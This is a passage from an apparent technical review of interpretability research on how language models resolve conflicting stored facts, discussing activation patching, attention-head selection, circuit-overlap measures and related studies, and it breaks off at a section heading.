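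The steering success rate (SSR) is the share of conflicts in which this happens. An intervention that breaks the model, so that it gives some third answer, does not count.

The clean model knows only the first version of each fact, so CMAP can steer the mixed model only toward that version. Pham and colleagues therefore kept only the conflicts in which the mixed model gave the second version, which left 486 to 503 of the 1,000 synthetic conflicts, depending on the model. The method also assumes that the two models represent information in compatible ways. This is plausible because both start from the same weights, and Prakash and colleagues found that the assumption held for Llama-7B and its fine-tuned versions.

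### Patching whole layers

Pham and colleagues first patched the whole attention block of one layer at a time. The table gives the highest SSR in percent, with the layer in brackets. Layers are numbered from 0.

| Model | Layers in model | Same-model patching, synthetic | CMAP, synthetic | CMAP, DynamicQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 23.5 (43) | 21.4 (44) | 14.1 (46) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | 72.6 (14) | 61.9 (14) | 42.5 (14) |
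| OPT-2.7B | 32 | 64.9 (28) | 66.5 (28) | 30.3 (28) |
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 62.6 (33) | 58.6 (35) | 27.4 (33) |

The most effective layers are all near the end of the network, in line with the entropy results. Success rates are lower on DynamicQA, the dataset based on Wikipedia facts, with drops ranging from 7 points in GPT-2 XL to 36 points in OPT-2.7B.

In GPT-2 XL, patching a single layer has little effect on most conflicts. Patching layer 44 with activations that support the first answer raises that answer's average lead in probability over the second from 1.7 to 7.3 percentage points, while patching it with activations that support the second answer puts the second ahead by an average of 3.8 points. Layers 43 and 44 also have the largest effects with reworded prompts.

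At layer 33 of Qwen3-4B, same-model patching has an SSR of 62.6 percent on synthetic conflicts, but CMAP has an SSR of 45.9 percent. In the January version, this drop appeared in university conflicts but not in company conflicts. Pham and colleagues suspect that some information in the clean model's activations disrupts the layer, but they leave the cause to future work. The drop could occur because a resolver depends on information that only the mixed model has, or because the two models represent universities differently.

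### Intervening on 30 heads

A layer contains heads with different functions, so Pham and colleagues next selected individual heads. For each conflict, they calculated every head's direct contribution to the logits of both answers and listed the 30 heads that contributed most to each answer. They chose 30 to make the results comparable with patching a whole layer, which has 25 to 32 heads in these models. Most of the selected heads are in the last layers, although Llama-3.2-1B and OPT-2.7B also have some in layer 0, where the logit lens is least reliable.

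They then tried four interventions to change the answer from "Oh" to "Uk":

- **Ablation** sets the outputs of the 30 heads for "Oh" to zero.
- **Activation patching** replaces those outputs with ones from the same model's run on another person.
- **CMAP** replaces them with the clean model's outputs for the same prompt.
- **JUICE**, the two-run method that Li and colleagues designed for conflicts between prompt and memory, amplifies the 30 heads for "Uk" by a factor of five.

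The table gives the SSR in percent. Pham and colleagues did not use same-model patching on DynamicQA, because it lacks suitable source prompts.

| Model | Ablation, synthetic | Activation patching, synthetic | CMAP, synthetic | JUICE, synthetic | Ablation, DynamicQA | CMAP, DynamicQA | JUICE, DynamicQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 64.6 | 77.2 | 68.1 | 96.0 | 43.4 | 47.8 | 77.7 |
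| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2 | 95.9 | 80.5 | 91.5 | 46.2 | 52.6 | 57.3 |
| OPT-2.7B | 47.6 | 98.6 | 97.8 | 99.4 | 51.6 | 61.1 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.5 | 98.4 | 92.1 | 83.9 | 33.1 | 35.4 | 48.3 |

CMAP works much better on selected heads than on a whole layer. In GPT-2 XL, selecting heads raises the SSR on synthetic conflicts from 21.4 to 68.1 percent, using only five more heads than a layer contains. The heads that matter for a conflict are therefore spread over several layers.

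JUICE's high success rates are less informative about how the model chooses. Suppose the selected heads contribute 6 to "Uk" and 5 to "Oh", while everything else contributes 2 and 4. The model answers "Oh", by 9 to 8. Multiplying the selected heads' contributions by five gives 32 for "Uk" and 29 for "Oh", so the answer flips. Strengthening heads that were picked because they support "Uk" would work whether or not the model has a resolver. Li and colleagues chose their heads from a few examples and applied them to other facts, but Pham and colleagues chose new heads for each conflict, so JUICE's success here is not evidence that the same heads work across facts.

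### Heads that support only one answer

Many heads appear in both lists for a conflict because they contribute strongly to both "Uk" and "Oh". Pham and colleagues excluded these heads and repeated the interventions with the heads that support only one answer.

They report the average number of heads left per conflict but don't make clear whether this number is for each answer or for the pair. If 7.5 heads remain for each answer, the two lists of 30 share 22.5 heads. If 7.5 remain in total, each answer has 3.75 heads of its own, and the lists share 26.25. The table gives both calculations.

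| Model | Heads left, synthetic | Heads left, DynamicQA | Heads in both lists if the count is per answer (synthetic / DynamicQA) | Heads in both lists if the count is per pair (synthetic / DynamicQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 13.4 | 10.6 | 16.6 / 19.4 | 23.3 / 24.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 7.5 | 5.0 | 22.5 / 25.0 | 26.2 / 27.5 |
| OPT-2.7B | 13.9 | 7.1 | 16.1 / 22.9 | 23.0 / 26.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 7.3 | 5.3 | 22.7 / 24.7 | 26.3 / 27.4 |

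On either reading, more than half of the top heads for one answer are also top heads for its rival, whereas random lists would share fewer than two heads. This overlap does not fit well with fully separate circuits for the two answers, but it doesn't show that the shared heads choose between them. After "University of", a head that raises the logits of all university names could appear in both lists without storing anything about Cavalli. Ranking heads by how much more they contribute to "Uk" than to the other universities would exclude such heads.

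Filtering made ablation much more effective on synthetic conflicts in three of the models. The SSR rose from 43.2 to 84.0 percent in Llama-3.2-1B, from 47.6 to 99.4 percent in OPT-2.7B and from 42.5 to 81.7 percent in Qwen3-4B, but only from 64.6 to 66.9 percent in GPT-2 XL. The unfiltered ablations probably did worse because removing a head that supports both answers weakens the intended answer as well as its rival. The filtered results are some of the best evidence that the stronger signal determines the answer. After a few heads that promote "Oh" are removed, the model usually answers "Uk", so support for "Uk" was already present. However, a resolver that compares the two signals could produce the same result.

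Filtering helped CMAP little or not at all. On synthetic conflicts, CMAP's SSR changed by less than 2 points in three models and fell by 12 points in Qwen3-4B. On DynamicQA, it fell in every model, such as from 52.6 to 34.0 percent in Llama-3.2-1B. Pham and colleagues suggest that patching relies on a broader, more redundant set of heads to reproduce the answer. If so, some heads that support both answers also carry information about which university the clean model learned.

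Pham and colleagues also use the filter to explain why interventions work less well on DynamicQA, where fewer specialised heads remain. The results across models do not strongly support this explanation, though four models are too few to rule it out. OPT-2.7B loses the largest share of its specialised heads, from 13.9 to 7.1, yet it has the smallest gap between the two datasets when JUICE uses only those heads (99.8 against 87.1 percent).

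### The universal-circuit test

Pham and colleagues looked for a universal circuit by searching the unfiltered lists of 30 heads for heads that recur across the 1,000 conflicts. A head qualified if it was among the top contributors to either answer in at least a given share of the conflicts. They tried thresholds from 50 to 80 percent in steps of 5 and used CMAP to patch all the heads that qualified. The lowest threshold, 50 percent, gave the best results.

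The table compares these shared heads with the 30 heads chosen separately for each conflict. The success rates are from *Where Knowledge Collides*. The last column in each half is the shared heads' SSR divided by the per-conflict SSR.

| Model | Shared heads / all heads | Shared SSR, synthetic | Per-conflict SSR, synthetic | Ratio | Shared SSR, DynamicQA | Per-conflict SSR, DynamicQA | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
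| GPT-2 XL | 5 / 1,200 | 4.7% | 68.1% | 7% | 2.8% | 47.8% | 6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 27 / 512 | 46.9% | 80.5% | 58% | 29.3% | 52.6% | 56% |
| OPT-2.7B | 14 / 1,024 | 33.1% | 97.8% | 34% | 16.1% | 61.1% | 26% |
| Qwen3-4B | 24 / 1,152 | 51.5% | 92.1% | 56% | 14.2% | 35.4% | 40% |

Pham and colleagues call these success rates modest and conclude that the models are unlikely to rely on a dedicated universal circuit. They propose that separate circuits extract different facts, and that the prompt determines which circuit has the stronger signal.

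The GPT-2 XL results fit this conclusion. But on synthetic conflicts in Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-4B, one fixed set of heads achieves more than half the success rate of heads chosen for each conflict, which is hard to reconcile with a separate set of heads for every fact. The shared heads also make up a sizeable part of each conflict's lists. In Llama-3.2-1B, each of the 27 shared heads appears in the lists for at least half of the conflicts, so an average conflict's two lists include at least 13.5 of them. Those two lists together contain about 34 to 38 different heads, depending on how the filter counts them, so at least 36 percent are shared. The equivalent minimum in GPT-2 XL is about 6 percent.

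The shared heads also do more than raise every university's logit. A head that did only this should produce nearly the same output in the clean and mixed models, since both receive the same prompt, and patching it would rarely change the answer. But patching flips about half of the synthetic conflicts in two models, which suggests that some shared heads carry information about the individual person, as the shared extraction heads view predicts.

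Research on how models learn biographical facts makes this view more plausible. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) describes a plateau in training when recall does not improve but attention circuits for retrieving people's attributes are forming. Its experiments with transplanted attention patterns suggest that these circuits affect how fast the model then learns. If a retrieval circuit forms before the model knows most of the individual facts, the model can later use it for many of them.

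### Unequal numbers of heads

The shared heads perform worst in the models with the fewest of them. They make up 0.4 percent of all heads in GPT-2 XL, 1.4 percent in OPT-2.7B, 2.1 percent in Qwen3-4B and 5.3 percent in Llama-3.2-1B. The ratios in the table rise in the same order on both datasets, so differences between models may partly reflect how many heads the researchers patched.

Another experiment by Pham and colleagues suggests that five heads are too few for GPT-2 XL. To find out why interventions worked less well in this model, they used CMAP on between 1 and 15 percent of each model's heads. Success rose steeply up to about 2 percent of heads in OPT-2.7B and Qwen3-4B and about 5 percent in GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.2-1B, then levelled off. For GPT-2 XL, 5 percent is 60 heads. Pham and colleagues conclude that their earlier interventions used too few heads in this model. They do not apply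 the same reasoning to the universal-circuit test, although they patched fewer heads there than in the smallest set in this experiment.

Suppressing only five heads can still have a large effect, depending on which heads are chosen. Pandere and colleagues suppressed the five heads that most favoured the prompt's answer in three base models. The share of conflicts in which the model followed the prompt fell by 83 percentage points in Gemma-3-4B, 41 in Qwen-2.5-3B and 31 in Llama-3.2-3B. Ablating five random late-layer heads barely changed that share. These conflicts were between prompt and memory, but they show that the small number of heads does not by itself explain GPT-2 XL's result. To separate the effect of the number of heads from the effect of which heads are chosen, researchers could compare ablating the five shared heads with ablating the five strongest heads for each conflict and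 with ablating five random late heads.

Patching one layer also uses the same heads for every conflict, so the layer-wise results provide another comparison. In OPT-2.7B, the 32 heads of layer 28 flipped 66.5 percent of synthetic conflicts, twice as many as the 14 shared heads did. The best layer achieved 77 percent of the per-conflict rate in Llama-3.2-1B, 68 percent in OPT-2.7B, 64 percent in Qwen3-4B and 31 percent in GPT-2 XL. These figures may be slightly optimistic because Pham and colleagues identified the best layers from the same results. Even so, the threshold search missed a more effective fixed set of heads in every model.

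The 50 percent threshold also makes it hard to find heads specific to one relation. About half of the synthetic conflicts concern universities and the other half companies. A head used in every university conflict but in no company conflict would appear in roughly 50 percent of all conflicts, so it could fall below the threshold if the search missed it in a few of them. Searching the two kinds of conflict separately would solve this.

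Pham and colleagues acknowledge that their selection procedure is relatively coarse, and they present the result as evidence against an easily discoverable shared circuit, not as proof that none exists. This is fair for GPT-2 XL, but the layer-wise results show that fixed sets of heads with large effects are easy to find in the other three models.

### MLP blocks

These interventions all target attention, and Pham and colleagues list the omission of MLP blocks as a limitation. They justify this focus by citing earlier studies that identified attention heads as the main components in conflicts between prompt and memory. That justification is weaker when both answers are in the weights, because a model needs attention to bring an answer from the prompt to the final position, whereas much of the literature that *The Future of Facts* (2026) reviews locates stored facts in MLP layers.

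An MLP block could also resolve the conflict. If earlier heads have written signals for both "Uk" and "Oh" into the residual stream at the final position, a later MLP block can respond to the combination and lower the weaker answer's logit. The search considered only heads, so it could not have found this mechanism even if the model used it for every conflict.

The success of patching heads also doesn't rule out an earlier choice by MLP blocks. If blocks at Cavalli's name favour one university, later heads may only carry that result forward. The clean model's head outputs depend on its own MLP blocks, so copying those outputs also copies whatever the blocks retrieved. Researchers could test this by applying CMAP to MLP blocks at the person's name and at the final position. They would need to test several blocks together, because later layers can partly compensate when one layer is missing.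 *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) cites this self-repair as a sign that models can retrieve a fact through more than one pathway.

### Connections between heads

Pham and colleagues selected heads by their direct contributions to the answers' logits, which misses heads that act through later heads. Their lists include only the heads that raise an answer's logit most, so they would also omit a head that resolves the conflict only by lowering the losing answer's logit.

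Prakash and colleagues used path patching to trace a circuit in Llama-7B backwards from the answer, and found four groups of heads. Only one group directly writes the object's name. The other three gather information about the boxes, work out the position of the right object and pass that position on. These three groups contain 40 of the 90 heads in the initial circuit. A search based on direct contributions would probably find the heads that write the answer but miss the earlier heads they depend on.

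Prakash and colleagues also tested whether their circuit was sufficient. They discarded redundant heads, leaving 72, and replaced the output of every other head with its average. The circuit reached 66 percent accuracy, the same as the full model, while random circuits of the same size scored close to zero. Pham and colleagues did not test whether the shared heads could resolve conflicts without the other heads.

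The same heads can also be connected in different ways. Pandere and colleagues used EAP-IG to score 87,000 to 390,000 connections per model, and compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Of all the heads that were in either version's top list, 60 to 82 percent were in both. For connections, the overlap was only 39 to 61 percent. The study compared versions of a model rather than facts, but two facts might likewise use the same heads with different connections.

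Pham and colleagues say that path patching or automated circuit discovery could still uncover shared structures that their method missed. They leave a detailed study of how components interact to future work.

### Patched activations contain the answer

CMAP cannot easily distinguish a component that chooses an answer from one that supplies it. The clean model's late heads carry a signal for "Uk" when it processes Cavalli's prompt. Copying their outputs into the mixed model adds that signal and removes some of the support for "Oh". This can flip the answer even if the heads play no part in choosing between the two.

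A low SSR for the shared heads is weak evidence against a universal resolver, just as a high SSR would be weak evidence for one. Suppose "Oh" has a logit of 6 and "Uk" a logit of 5, and a universal resolver subtracts 2 from whichever answer is behind. The mixed model then answers "Oh", with logits of 6 and 3. The clean model has no conflict, so its resolver does nothing. Patching in the clean resolver's output restores the logits to 6 and 5, and the model still answers "Oh". The SSR would be zero in every such conflict, even though the resolver is active in all of them.

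Pham and colleagues do not list this problem among their limitations. Prakash and colleagues faced a similar ambiguity in Llama-7B and resolved it by using prompts where each possible signal would lead to a different answer. They patched activations from a second prompt about boxes into the first. Patching heads that carry the object itself should make the model name the object from the second prompt, while patching heads that carry only a position should make it name whatever is at that position in the first prompt. The group of heads that writes the answer carried the object, while most heads in two of the earlier groups carried its position.

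A similar test could work for knowledge conflicts. Researchers could train a model on two versions of each person's biography that differ in a general way, such as how often they appear. The model might then give the more frequent answer for one person, say the University of Zinl, and the less frequent answer for Cavalli. Researchers could patch the shared heads' outputs from the first person's prompt into Cavalli's. If the heads carry answers, the model should move towards "Zinl". If they carry a signal to use the more frequent version, the model should instead give Cavalli's more frequent university, which never appears in the other person's biographies.

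### Edited facts

Model editing may also leave two answers in the weights. Methods such as ROME and MEMIT change selected weights so that a model gives a new answer to a question. The edits are sometimes superficial, meaning that certain prompts bring back the original answer. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) found that, in such cases in Llama 3 8B Instruct, particular attention heads in later layers bring information about the original fact to the final position. Ablating these heads partly prevented the original answer from returning.

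This agrees with Pham and colleagues' finding that late heads matter when both facts are stored, and here the model learned the original answer from ordinary pretraining instead of invented biographies. But the heads promote the original answer, so it isn't clear that they resolve the conflict. *One Mask to Rule Them All* points out that research on these failures does not explain what suppresses the original answer when an edit succeeds. A component that suppressed the original answers of many unrelated edited facts would be a strong candidate for a shared resolver. The model would not need such a component if each edit only gave the new answer a stronger signal.

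## Measuring how much the circuits for different facts overlap

The threshold search found 27 heads in Llama-3.2-1B that recur in at least half of the conflicts. To interpret this count, researchers need to know how many heads would recur by chance and how much overlap to expect between any two circuits in the same model.

### Measures of overlap

The simplest measure is the Jaccard index, which divides the number of components that two circuits share by the number that appear in either:

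$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

It is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with nothing in common. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, add three measures that compare many circuits at once. They start from *n* inputs, such as 1,000 addition problems, and find a separate circuit *C*ᵢ for each. The consensus circuit at threshold *P* contains every component that appears in at least that share of the individual circuits:

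$$S_P = \Big\{\, c : \tfrac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[c \in C_i] \ge P \,\Big\}$$

Reuse@P is the average share of an individual circuit that belongs to the consensus circuit:

$$\text{Reuse@}P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S_P \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

A component can recur without mattering, so the next measure, necessity, involves an ablation. Removing any part of a network does some damage. Li and Subramani therefore compare the consensus circuit with a random set *R* from the rest of the model, which has the same number of heads and the same number of MLP blocks:

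$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{acc}(R \text{ removed}) - \text{acc}(S_P \text{ removed})}{\text{acc}(\text{nothing removed})}$$

The specificity gap shows whether a circuit matters more for its own task than for others. If Δ(*A*, *B*) is the drop in accuracy on task *A* after removing the circuit for task *B*, and there are *T* tasks, then

$$\text{gap}(A) = \Delta(A,A) - \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{B \ne A} \Delta(A,B)$$

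A gap near zero means that removing another task's circuit hurts task *A* as much as removing its own.

As an example, suppose a model recalls the universities of four people, each with a circuit of three heads.

| Person | Heads in the circuit |
|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, c |
| 2 | a, b, d |
| 3 | a, b, e |
| 4 | a, f, g |

The circuits for persons 1 and 2 share two of their four distinct heads, so their Jaccard index is 0.5. For persons 1 and 4, the index is 0.2. Head a appears in all four circuits and head b in three, so the consensus circuit at a 50 percent threshold is {a, b}. It covers two thirds of each of the first three circuits and one third of the last, for an average Reuse@50% of 7/12, or 58 percent. At a 100 percent threshold, only head a remains, and reuse falls to 33 percent.

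Suppose the model answers 90 percent of university questions correctly, 30 percent after heads a and b are removed, and 75 percent after two random heads are removed. Necessity is (75 − 30)/90 = 0.5. Removing a and b lowers accuracy on universities by 60 points. If removing the circuit for companies lowers it by 50 points, the specificity gap is 60 − 50 = 10 points. Heads a and b recur, and removing them lowers accuracy more than removing random heads does, but most of the drop is not specific to universities.

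To adapt the measures to knowledge conflicts, researchers should look for a resolver by counting how often the model's choice changes, rather than by measuring accuracy. A model without its resolver might still name one of Niels Cavalli's two universities every time, so its accuracy might not drop. To test for per-fact circuits, researchers should also treat each fact as a task, with different wordings of that fact as the inputs. A per-fact circuit should then show high reuse across wordings and a large specificity gap between facts.

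### How often a head would recur by chance

In the threshold search, Pham and colleagues listed 30 heads for each of the two answers, so one conflict can involve up to 60 of the 512 heads in Llama-3.2-1B. If the lists were random, a given head would appear in a given conflict with a probability of at most *p* = 60/512, or 0.117. Over 1,000 conflicts it would appear about 117 times, with a standard deviation of about 10. To pass the threshold, it would have to appear 500 times. A standard inequality, the Chernoff bound, limits the probability of that:

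$$\Pr(X \ge n/2) \;\le\; \big[4p(1-p)\big]^{n/2} = 0.414^{500} < 10^{-191}$$

If the lists of heads were random, no heads should recur this way, but the search found 27 that do. In GPT-2 XL, a random head would appear in at most 5 percent of conflicts, yet five heads appeared in at least half. Even the model with the fewest recurring heads has far more than random lists would produce.

However, this baseline is too easy to beat. The selected heads cluster in the last layers, which write closest to the logits, so late heads are more likely to appear on any list. A stricter baseline would draw every conflict's heads at random from a limited pool of late heads. The filtering results suggest that the two lists for a conflict in Llama-3.2-1B contain about 34 to 38 different heads in total. A typical head would then reach the 50 percent threshold by chance only if the pool held no more than 68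 to 76 heads, which is little more than two of the model's 16 layers. Clustering by depth could therefore explain some of the recurrence, but it would explain all of it only if nearly every selected head came from about two layers. Researchers could check this by replacing each conflict's heads with random heads from the same layers, keeping the number per layer fixed, and counting how many heads still reach the threshold.

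The calculation also treats the conflicts as independent, although many involve the same universities. This matters less because each university appears in only about 40 of the 1,000 conflicts. A head tied to one university would appear far fewer than 500 times, so the recurring heads must be used for many people and many answers.

Recurrence on this scale is good evidence that conflicts share heads, but not that those heads resolve the conflicts. A head that raises the score of every invented name equally could recur in all 1,000 conflicts without changing which name the model outputs. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) describes a similar ambiguity. Heads selected on symbolic problems also had an effect on problems in ordinary language, but both tasks ended in a yes-or-no answer, so the heads might have been processing the answer rather than the evidence. The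 same ambiguity applies to the university prompts in SynWikiBio, which all call for the same type of name.

Researchers could identify heads that merely promote names by ranking heads the same way for the 1,000 people in the dataset who have only one biography. Such heads should recur about as often for these people as for people whose facts conflict.

### Six tasks and two ways of counting

Li and Subramani measured how much overlap to expect between unrelated circuits. Their six tasks were two-digit addition, logical expressions, identifying which of two people receives an object, finding an object's colour in a short passage, and school science questions at two levels of difficulty. None of these tasks involves a knowledge conflict. The researchers used five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. For each task, they extracted circuits using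 1,000 examples and measured accuracy on 200 others.

The researchers measured overlap at two levels. At the component level, the units are attention heads and whole MLP blocks, and each model has between 234 and 1,188 of them. At the neuron level, the units are individual MLP neurons, and each model has between 229,376 and 350,208. The researchers scored the units with EAP-IG and a second attribution method, relevance patching (RelP), which changes how the backward pass distributes credit among components. They defined the circuit for one example as the 10 percent of units with the highest scores, and a consensus circuit as the units that appeared in the circuits for at least half of the examples.

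| Measure | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Mean necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Mean specificity gap, in points | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Component circuits recur from example to example, but under EAP-IG they are hardly specific to their task. Removing the addition circuit hurts performance on the science questions about as much as removing the science circuit does. Neuron circuits are much more specific, but only about 4 percent of the neurons in a typical example's circuit belong to the consensus circuit. This pattern held under both zero ablation and mean ablation.

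Components can also recur across circuits without being important. Component circuits for logical expressions had high reuse but low necessity, so the recurring components mattered little more than random ones. Researchers therefore have to test the effect of removing heads that recur across conflicts before concluding that the model depends on them.

Some of the overlap between tasks comes from using units as large as whole heads and MLP blocks. Gemma 2 2B has 208 heads and 26 MLP blocks. A circuit with 10 percent of these components contains 24, and under EAP-IG nearly all of them are MLP blocks. Any two sets of 24 blocks out of 26 share at least 22, so their Jaccard index is at least 22/26, or about 0.85, regardless of the tasks. Li and Subramani measured 0.83 and 0.88 in the two Gemma models, where a few heads take the place of blocks. In the Llama and Qwen models, where the circuits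 contain many more heads, the index was between 0.45 and 0.49. That is still well above the roughly 0.05 expected for two random selections of a tenth of the components.

The circuits seem to overlap less in their attention heads than these figures suggest. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belong to the consensus circuits of all six tasks. Fourteen are MLP blocks and three are heads, although the circuit for an average example contains 42 to 53 heads. None of the three seems to choose between answers. One attends mainly to the marker at the start of the text, as heads often do when they are inactive, and the other two attend to whichever tokens the task depends on.

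To test whether the unshared components were specific to their task, the researchers also removed only the components that were in one task's circuit and not in another's. Removing those for addition reduced the model's accuracy by 95 percent on addition and by 25 percent on the other tasks. For each of the other five tasks, the removal damaged unrelated tasks about as much as the task itself. Components exclusive to one circuit may therefore be noise from the attribution method, or parts that the task uses but doesn't depend on.

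The measured overlap depended heavily on the attribution method. For the same task in the same model, the component circuits from EAP-IG and RelP had an average Jaccard index of only 0.23, while the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks averaged 0.56. A researcher who found one fact's circuit with EAP-IG and another's with RelP would probably conclude that the facts had separate circuits, even if the model processed them identically.

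Before concluding that two facts use separate circuits, researchers should measure how much the circuit for a single fact overlaps with itself when they reword the prompt or change the method. If Cavalli's circuit for "Ukopnwm" has a Jaccard index of 0.3 with its own reworded version, then an index of 0.3 with another person's circuit is not evidence that the two circuits are separate.

It is unclear how far these results apply to conflicts. The science questions are the closest match because they require stored facts, but they are multiple choice, so the prompt contains every candidate answer and the model only has to produce a letter. A task made up of 1,000 different questions is also much broader than a single fact. The study does show that component circuits normally overlap a lot in these models, even those for addition and school science, so a large overlap between the circuits for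 two conflicts would not by itself be evidence of a mechanism for conflicts.

### What studies of ordinary recall show

Research on facts without conflicts gives more direct evidence about whether different facts use separate circuits. In 2022 Dai and colleagues proposed that individual facts depend on a few MLP neurons, called knowledge neurons. In the model BERT, they scored neurons on several wordings of each fact and kept those that scored highly on most of them, which left about four neurons per fact. They then compared pairs of facts to check that the neurons did not just respond to language in general. Two facts with different relations shared 0.09 neurons on average, and two facts with the same relation shared 1.23.

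The first figure is strong evidence against a general-purpose set of neurons. But the second means that nearly a third of a fact's neurons also serve another fact with the same relation, so the separation is partly by relation. The filtering step also tilts the result towards separation, because it was designed to discard neurons that do not consistently support a given fact.

*Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers* cites later work that found different types of knowledge in the same areas of a model, and suggests that the account based on knowledge neurons may be too simple. It describes circuits in terms of the connections between a model's components. For each type of knowledge in GPT-2 medium, the researchers removed connections one at a time and kept those whose removal made the correct answer sufficiently less likely. The resulting circuits had between 92 and 573 connections.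 The researchers then ran each circuit alone on facts not used to find it, and counted how often the correct answer was among the ten most likely tokens.

On average, the circuits succeeded on 47 percent of these new facts, compared with 44 percent for the full model and none for random circuits of the same size. For the languages of countries, the circuit scored 75 percent and the full model 16 percent, perhaps because components outside the circuit interfere with the answer. For the inside colours of fruits, the circuit scored 13 percent and the full model 93 percent. The result for capitals is uninformative because neither the circuit nor the full model got any of the new facts right.

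The successes on new facts are evidence against a wholly separate circuit for each fact, but the test is lenient because the right answer only has to be in the top ten. A circuit that only makes the names of widely spoken languages more likely could often pass without recalling anything about the country. The results suggest that facts within some relations share circuitry, but part of that circuitry may only promote the right type of answer.

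*Time Course MechInterp* (Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) sorted the attention heads of OLMo-7B by how widely they contribute across tokens. The study traced which components contributed to each token in 160 facts from ten relations, at 40 points early in training and in the finished model. A head counted as general if it contributed to more than 10 percent of all tokens on average. A relation-specific head passed that threshold only for the answers to one or more relations, and a fact-specific head only for the answers to individual facts.

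Of the finished model's 1,024 heads, 233 were general, 78 were relation-specific and 99 were fact-specific. At the first checkpoint, the counts were 94, 8 and 11, respectively. The model relied mostly on general heads early in training and developed more specialised ones later. This mixture gives some support to both hypotheses, because the model uses some heads for nearly all facts and others for very few.

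The fact-specific heads are less exclusive than their name suggests. Each relation contains 12 to 20 facts, so a head that contributes to one answer in each of the ten relations would stay below the 10 percent threshold in all of them and count as fact-specific, even though it contributes to ten facts. There are also fewer of these heads than facts, so not every fact can have its own.

Fact-specific heads had a 48 percent chance of keeping that role from one checkpoint to the next, compared with 95 percent for general heads. Some of this turnover may be real reorganisation, and some may come from heads close to the threshold. Comparisons between a clean and a mixed model therefore call for caution, because further training on biographies could change which heads look specific to a fact, even if the fact is the same in both models.

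In *Bridging the Language Gap*, Sun, Huang and colleagues held the fact constant and varied the language. For example, they asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the capital of the country where the actress Anna Faris is a citizen, and it answered "Washington" in English and "Toronto" in Italian. Across 100 such questions, four languages shared seven of their ten most important attention heads. They also shared a large group of neurons, while smaller groups were specific to one language. Removing the 40 most important heads or the 50 most important neurons reduced accuracy almost to zero, while removing random ones had hardly any effect.

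The Anna Faris case resembles a conflict because one model gives two incompatible answers to the same question. Sun and colleagues traced the difference to a shared head that attends to neurons for America when the question is in English and to neurons for Canada when it is in Italian. When they amplified the America neurons and suppressed the Canada neurons, the Italian answer became "Washington". So a shared head can lead to either answer depending on what it attends to, which fits the view that facts share extraction heads. The two answers seem to use separate neurons, but these are specific to a country rather than a fact, so the same America neurons should help with any question that involves the United States.

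Researchers can use a permutation test to find which of these groupings explains an overlap. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) uses one to compare neurons across tasks. It takes the average overlap between tasks from the same domain, subtracts the average overlap between tasks from different domains, and then recalculates the difference 10,000 times with the domain labels shuffled. Researchers could run the same test on circuits for conflicting facts, grouping them by relation, then by university, then by person. If the difference is larger than in nearly all of the shuffles when the circuits are grouped by relation, but not when they are grouped by university, the shared part belongs to the relation.

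### Heads, neurons and features

The same computation can look shared or separate depending on the unit used to measure it. If one fact uses 50 of the 1,000 neurons in an MLP block and another fact uses a different 50, the two circuits have a Jaccard index of 1 when counted in blocks and 0 when counted in neurons. Hakimi and colleagues found that all 32 MLP blocks in OLMo-7B contributed to the answers and that most looked general, but they warn that a larger unit is more likely to look general because it contains more parts. A head is smaller than an MLP block, but it can still carry different information for different facts.

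Measuring overlap in smaller units, such as neurons, can understate how much two circuits have in common. One neuron might do on one example what a different neuron does on another, so the circuits would look separate even though the computation is the same. Measured reuse can also be low because of noise, since scores based on a single example vary a good deal.

Li and Subramani tested sparse-autoencoder features, each of which can combine many neurons, in Gemma 2 2B and found that they behaved much like neurons. Average reuse was 17 percent for features and 9 percent for neurons, compared with at least 91 percent on every task for components. The specificity gap was 28 percent of baseline accuracy for features, 30 percent for neurons and about zero for components. The main advantage of features was that they produced smaller circuits. The average consensus circuit contained 226 features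 or 2,242 neurons, and the two types did about equally well on the other measures.

One of these results, from the task of identifying who receives an object, bears closely on conflicts. The model completes sentences such as "Bilbo gave Sting to" with one of two names from earlier in the sentence. Removing the 256 features that recurred in at least half of the examples left accuracy at 100 percent. But when the researchers removed the top tenth of features for each example separately, the log-probability of the right name fell by 12 to 20 nats, a drop in probability by a factor of at least 160,000. They concluded that the recurring features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from one example to the next.

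If conflicts work the same way, the units that recur across biographies would represent the phrase "University of" and the type of answer it calls for, while the units that favour Ukopnwm over Ohfgrgr would vary from person to person. Each fact would then have its own mechanism, even though these mechanisms run through shared heads. A search for recurring units would find the first group but miss the second, which determines the answer.

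The same conflicts in the same model could therefore show different amounts of overlap depending on the unit compared. MLP blocks would probably look almost entirely shared, heads partly shared, and neurons or features mostly separate, so a claim that conflicts have one circuit or many is incomplete unless the unit is specified. Pham and colleagues counted only heads, so the low recurrence they found in GPT-2 XL and the higher recurrence in Llama-3.2-1B are findings about heads.

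## Testing whether circuits that look different do the same work

Suppose one search finds a set of heads for Niels Cavalli's university, and a second search finds a mostly different set for another person's. The model may retrieve the two facts by separate mechanisms, or it may use a single mechanism and each search found only part of it. A transfer test helps distinguish these cases by applying the circuit found on one fact to the other.

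### How one mechanism can yield many circuits

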